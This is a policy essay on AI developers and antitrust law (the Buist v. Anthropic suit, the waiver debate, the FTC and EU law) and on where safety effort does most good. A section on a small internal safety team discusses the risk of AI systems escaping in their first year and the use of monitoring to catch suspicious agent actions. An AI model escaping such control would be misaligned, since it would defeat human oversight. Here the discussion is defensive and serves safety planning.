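Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the four developers agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a subscription less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

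The complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's September essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as the confirmation. Lehane said that OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The complaint also cites Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky.

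The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

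SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this in late October. On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether any agreement was illegal.

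The case looks fairly weak on the public evidence. Altman accepted no particular limit, Musk wrote three words, and METR found that Anthropic sped up in the weeks after the essay. Lehane's remark is the most useful evidence for the plaintiffs, but they would still need to show that the companies were working on a slowdown rather than on tests or security. The lawsuit may matter more as a warning, because if the four companies signed a precise agreement and kept to it, the next plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

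### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Both can be right, because a developer can admit outside evaluators without anyone's permission but needs legal protection before agreeing with a rival to stop a training run.

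The request soon looked broader. In October, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use both to keep out competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some smaller technology companies shared the worry.

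The DOJ was more encouraging. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2020, during the pandemic, the department aimed to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days.

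Such letters and guidance don't bind everyone. According to Mondaq, an agency can announce how it will use its own discretion but can't create a new exemption, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Informal approval offers even less protection. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court said officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme would not have given the companies immunity. Developers therefore can't assume that an accord signed at the White House protects whatever they agree to at later meetings.

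Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, and it has already given the president a limited power of this kind. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between rival companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying it out. It used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. The president must first find a possible threat to national defence, and Trump seems unlikely to do that while he calls fear of AI a hoax.

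### What the FTC is investigating

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies in a consumer protection inquiry separate from the dispute over pacing. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency will examine whether the companies used unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The FTC planned to demand information and seek testimony from top executives.

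The FTC's inquiry into consumer risks at Anthropic and OpenAI began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from the agency's 2024 competition study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

The FTC is also investigating METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). So people who advise or evaluate developers may have to hand over documents and pay lawyers even if they have done nothing wrong, which is a serious burden for a small organisation.

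The inquiry could also make safety promises more valuable. The FTC has long treated a company's broken promises about privacy as deception, and it could apply the same reasoning to a developer that publishes a safety policy and ignores it. If an adviser then persuaded a company to make a precise promise, that promise would have some legal force. But company lawyers know this and may make the promises vaguer.

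### The European Union

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum, and it didn't need to show that they had fixed prices. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

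Those companies had agreed to make their products less clean, so the Commission might treat an agreement to make AI safer more leniently. Article 101 also allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are no greater than necessary and substantial competition remains. But the companies have to prove that they meet all these conditions, and a general slowdown would be hard to present as technical progress.

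European law may also apply to companies that never deal with each other directly. Berger explains in *Emerging antitrust risks in the expanded use of AI* that, under the Commission's guidelines, rivals who use the same pricing algorithm will probably break the law in some cases even without a direct agreement. European lawyers would probably ask similar questions about an auditor whose tests trigger pauses at several developers, even though the auditor isn't setting prices.

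### Whether the danger is overstated

Some lawyers think developers worry too much about competition law. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), examined proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU law, and argued that many could comply if carefully designed. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that American developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

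Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, thinks existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division, also under Biden, says genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", but also suggest how companies could structure safety talks without one.

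Felstead disagrees. He argues that even if a safety agreement would eventually survive in court, a company's chief lawyer has to consider the years of litigation and the risk of triple damages. Federal officials can promise not to sue, but they can't stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing. The case against the four developers supports Felstead on this point, because it came six days after Amodei's essay, before anyone had announced a shared limit.

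The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of coordination. Kanter is writing about work such as sharing information about threats, and Felstead about an agreement to stop. The antitrust risk is probably overstated for incident reports, joint research and open tests, and a developer that cites antitrust law as a reason to avoid all of them is either too timid or disingenuous. The risk is real for limits on training and computing power, which are unfortunately the measures most likely to slow AI down.

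A company can also use antitrust law as a respectable excuse for not doing something it never wanted to do. Woodward's offer of a meeting makes this easier to test. A company that wants to agree on a limit could submit a specific proposal and ask for a business review letter. If it complains about the law for months without asking for one, the law probably isn't its main reason for not agreeing.

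### Where an adviser can help

An adviser can start by separating the legally safe work from the legally risky work, so that a dispute over pausing doesn't delay a common form for incident reports. For joint research, the adviser can help the partners notify the government and get the law's protection. For anything closer to a limit on development, writing down exactly what the companies want to do and showing it to the DOJ first would be sensible. A good test case would be an exception to METR's confidentiality rules for warnings about failed safety tests, as long as the warnings leave out release dates.

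Companies can also achieve some coordination through separate decisions. An adviser could publish a standard and let each company decide for itself whether to adopt it. This gives rivals less assurance than a contract would, but outsiders can still check whether each company keeps its word.

A law may be the most useful thing to draft for limiting training. Felstead points out that companies aren't conspiring if they stop training because a statute requires it. Developers can generally lobby for such a statute together, because American courts protect joint requests to the government even when the companies would profit from them. Congress seems unlikely to pass one soon, but a detailed draft that several developers publicly support would be ready if another serious incident changed that.

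Advisers should also be careful about carrying messages between developers. Someone who tells OpenAI that Anthropic will pause if OpenAI does may be trying to solve a coordination problem, but a plaintiff could describe the same conversation as negotiating a cartel. In Europe, the adviser could be liable too. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, €348,000 for organising meetings and providing other services to cartels of chemical companies, although it didn't sell the chemicals. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. An adviser who works with several developers therefore needs an antitrust lawyer before the first joint meeting.

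## Would the same effort do more elsewhere?

Even if advising AI companies does a lot of good, a capable person or a donor could instead help write laws, put public pressure on the companies, or support safety work by a company's own staff. Comparing these options means asking what one more person would add to each.

### What one more person adds

The marginal value of a kind of work is the good that one more person or dollar would do, given everyone who already works on it. This can be very different from the value of the work as a whole. The first lawyer to read a developer's charter may find a serious flaw, but after nineteen lawyers have read it, probably only minor errors are left to find.

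A rough rule is that the value of one more person falls in proportion to the number already there:

value of one more person ≈ k ÷ n

Here n is the number of people already doing the work, and k combines how much the problem matters with how much effort helps to solve it. Suppose that 100 people advise companies and 20 draft laws (both numbers are invented). If k is the same for both, one more drafter does five times as much good as one more adviser. If k is five times as large for advising, one more person does equal good in either job. The rule fails when a field is empty because nothing works there, or when a team needs several people before it can do anything.

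The think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, Dickens's review of where more effort would help. Dickens concluded that the field has plenty of researchers but too few people who get ideas adopted. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and he puts funding for getting safety ideas implemented at less than 10% of funding for research. These are quick estimates, and Dickens spent only three months on the review and has no background in policy. But the gap is large enough that it would probably remain even if the estimates were quite far off.

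An adviser who writes another paper on how to set up an ethics board joins the crowded group of researchers, but one who works with a company's lawyers until it appoints an auditor is doing the neglected work, since Dickens wants ideas to reach companies as well as governments. He mostly prefers advocacy aimed at governments, yet one of his four favourite projects is persuading developers to train their models to be friendlier to animals. People at AI companies told him that getting a company to pay attention to this wasn't too difficult, and one frontier developer was already using a test for it. We would expect this if the request took little effort to meet and few people had made it.

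*Survey of AI safety* includes the opinion that a shortage of talent, not of funding, holds the field back. METR seems to be an example, since it might gain a lot from another person who could do the job of its team inside Anthropic and little from another million dollars.

### What experts were asked in 2022

The most direct attempt to compare priorities is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term consequences, and 107 replied.

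An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" and less specific than a particular project. In global health, an example is developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. The survey listed 53 such goals for AI governance and asked people how they would feel about funding going to each one. It also asked when they expected very powerful AI to arrive, what their overall plan was for getting through its arrival, and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

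Survey questions about funding get closer to marginal value than questions about whether a practice is good. Schuett and colleagues found that nearly all their respondents wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, but someone can want that and still think the next dollar should go to a campaign. Even the Rethink Priorities question about funding doesn't make respondents choose among goals, because they can feel good about funding all 53.

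The announcement of the survey doesn't include the rankings of the goals aimed at companies. Rethink Priorities put the results in a linked folder and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing them. The survey is therefore hard to use in a public argument about priorities, and people on either side of this argument should be wary of claims that "the experts" preferred their option.

The ranking would be out of date in any case. One of the researchers, commenting on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, regretted that they had carried it out before ChatGPT and other events that "majorly changed the landscape", for example by opening opportunities in policy. When people answered the survey, no developer had published a frontier safety policy and no American state had passed a law on frontier models. In April 2023, Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *12 tentative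 ideas for US AI policy* that much had changed in the two years since he had found it difficult to say which goals would clearly help. All 12 of his ideas were for the US government. A new version of the survey could ask people how they would divide ten skilled staff among companies, legislatures and campaigns.

### Writing laws instead

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least yearly, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure about every 13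 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also lets a new state office write further rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has passed a law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code is stricter than California's law in one respect, because it generally expects signatories to have independent evaluators assess their most capable models. Meta refused to sign it.

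In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. He wanted outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The table compares California's law with the proposal that Anthropic released alongside the essay.

| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
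|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | More than 10²⁵ |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | At least one independent evaluator publishes a review |
| A model too dangerous to release | The state can't block it | The government can block or deter its release |
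| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Tied to global revenue, and higher for repeat offenders |

Amodei says he didn't ask sooner because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a strict law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now worries that governments are at least a year behind. If both claims are right, the time for writing a good law was short and may already be running out.

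Legislation's large advantage over advice is that it binds companies whose leaders would never agree to meet an adviser. But legislators also avoid measures that cost companies a lot. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill than SB 53, after the technology industry objected. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's section on outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying also weakened SB 53, and explained in a later article that late amendments narrowed the group of employees whom the law protects if they report a danger. So the objection from incentives applies to legislatures too, and a person who turns from companies to legislation for this reason may be disappointed.

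Dickens is more hopeful about weak laws. After a brief look at historical examples, he thought that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than not, though he also found cases where it didn't.

Laws also make some advice more valuable. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and lets the government check their claims. Before the law, an adviser had to persuade a company to write a framework at all. Now large developers must write one, so advisers can focus on what goes into it. The law also punishes materially false statements about compliance, so a company that makes a precise promise on an adviser's suggestion can't ignore it as safely as before, although it can still revise the promise.

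The two kinds of work compete for people who understand both law and AI. Dickens found that few people were drafting bills about extreme risks from AI, and one person who had drafted such bills told him they wished more people would. Legislators often sponsor bills that somebody else has written, and specialist law firms can do much of the drafting. Doing one kind of work can also make the other harder, because an adviser who testifies for a bill while the company lobbies against it might not be invited back.

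For a lawyer who could do either job equally well, drafting laws looks like the better choice at the end of 2026. Three states have already passed such laws, and New York's new office has rules to write. The main risk is that the federal government overrides the states. President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, and Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. Anthropic also plans to support that proposal with substantial funding, so a donor would probably achieve more by paying independent drafters to work on whatever Anthropic left out.

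### Pressure from outside

The cage-free egg campaign that Karnofsky admires succeeded partly because a company gives in when it expects resistance to cost more than agreement. A supermarket that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one product, and it can work out the amount beforehand. A developer that delays a model can't predict its loss, which might be a few weeks of sales or its place at the frontier for good. A protest that persuades a supermarket may therefore have no effect on a developer.

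However, a close race also makes a developer easier to hurt. If a few weeks matter that much, so does a scandal that distracts executives or a dispute that drives away several good researchers. Campaigners might use this to win small concessions, but it seems much less likely to win them a long pause, since a developer loses more by agreeing to a larger request.

Another difference is that nobody can check a promise of "adequate safeguards" the way an inspector can check whether a hen is in a cage. Companies are happy to make vague promises because breaking them is hard to detect. Before campaigners can demand something useful from a developer, somebody has to work out what to demand, how to test for it and who should do the testing, and advisers are well suited to this.

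Grading the companies publicly is a milder form of pressure. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. Anthropic came first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Meta's improvement is what a believer in public grading would hope for, though Meta may have had other reasons. But xAI faced the same embarrassment and got worse, and Axios reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. Grades by themselves don't seem to have stopped this. Mistral's last place is also a warning against relying on law alone, since the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. (The EU could not yet fine developers under its rules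 for such models when the index came out.)

Pressure and advice work best together when they come from different organisations. In animal welfare, Compassion in World Farming works closely with food companies, while The Humane League is willing to shame them. A company tired of being shamed has more reason to listen to Compassion in World Farming. An organisation that tried to do both with an AI developer would probably lose its access, because few executives want to share confidential plans with someone who may organise a protest about them.

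Campaigns and advice don't compete much for staff, because most campaign organisers and volunteers could not redesign a board of directors, and most governance experts would make poor organisers. But they do compete for donors, and a donor who thinks companies already have enough good suggestions should prefer to fund campaigns.

### A small team inside

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* describes what ten worried employees could do at a careless company. A careful developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use. The ten employees have no hope of imposing that standard. They have little political capital, so they can only do things that the company finds easier to allow than to stop.

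This means their measures have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also can't interfere with other teams' work, because the company will reverse anything that slows another team down. The ten can build something as complicated as they like, as long as no one else has to deal with it.

Commenters on the essay doubted that this leaves much to do. One, who has experience at Google, thought that "approximately zero" useful measures leave everybody's work unaffected, but then conceded that the ten might be able to check records of how staff had used AI. The same commenter expected them to get about 0.3% of the computing power. At OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, that would be equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips, compared with about 51,000 for Shlegeris's 3%. The commenter agreed that the smaller amount was enough for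 useful work. Others worried that a company might stop hiring people who are concerned about AI, or move its most dangerous project to a small group that the ten never hear about.

These limits affect governance advice more than technical work. An internal audit or an extra approval before launch almost always makes somebody's job harder, and Shlegeris expects a careless company to reject measures that do that. At such a company, an engineer who can quietly install better monitoring would probably do more good than someone with a plan for a risk committee. The adviser has a better chance at a company whose leaders will accept some inconvenience.

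The number of safety-minded people already at a company also matters. A commenter on the essay who has talked to many former employees of AI companies reported usually advising safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them. The commenter thought one more employee would make much less difference at Anthropic, where many people already want to put reasonable safety measures in place.

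Outsiders can make a small team more effective. Shlegeris suggests that if the careless company is ahead of everyone, more responsible companies should perhaps concentrate on safety methods that the leader can import. If several companies are about level, he thinks the team should concentrate on preventing a disaster at its own company and leave research for the public good to others. A governance adviser could help in either case by writing procedures that a small team can adopt without asking the board, such as a short checklist for reviewing a suspicious action by an AI agent.

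Taking a job at a developer means losing neutrality, which is hard to regain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that neutrality is much of what a nonprofit has to offer, and that he had none to offer because he is married to Anthropic's president. He therefore gave up less by joining the company than most people would. Someone whom both companies and legislators trust should think harder before giving up their neutrality, especially while developers are short of credible evaluators.

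### Who should advise

Most people can't choose freely among these options, because executives listen to few outsiders. The people who have influenced developers so far had either a skill the company lacked or an existing relationship with its leaders. ARC Evals knew how to test models for dangerous capabilities, and the lawyers who worked on Anthropic's Trust knew how to write a corporate charter. A talented graduate with general ideas about responsible AI has neither and would probably do more good elsewhere, at least at first.

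Access is scarce in politics too. Dickens cites *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book, which found that most factors did not predict whether lobbying succeeded. One of the best predictors was how many of the lobbyists had been government policymakers. A former legislative aide would therefore probably do more good working on laws, even if someone who used to run a bank's audit department would do more by advising companies.

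How much good an adviser can do also depends on which company will listen. Anthropic already has a Trust, six embedded evaluators and many employees who worry about catastrophe, so it is less likely to be missing an obvious idea. A trusted adviser at xAI or DeepSeek would have far more left to fix. Both companies may be much less likely to follow advice, but someone who already knows the leaders of either one has a rare advantage and should probably use it.

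### When to offer advice

Advice is easiest to accept before a rule is final, and the new laws make it easier to predict when rules will be written or revised. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so an adviser can send a few precise suggestions well before the next version is due. Advisers can also send suggestions to New York's new office as it writes its rules. The White House accord's regular meetings on standards give advisers another chance to propose specific terms.

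After an incident, executives may consider measures they rejected a month earlier, but they have very little time. California gives a developer only 24 hours to report a critical incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. The company will call people it already knows. OpenAI turned to METR and Redwood after the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. So an adviser who wants to be useful in an emergency has to build the relationship beforehand, when the work may seem to achieve nothing.

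Advice is most likely to work when the company asks for it, because someone there already wants to act. But companies mostly ask about problems they are willing to discuss. A developer might want help with the wording of an incident report and never mention that its safety team reports to the head of product. An adviser should answer the question, then ask about the safety team in the same meeting.
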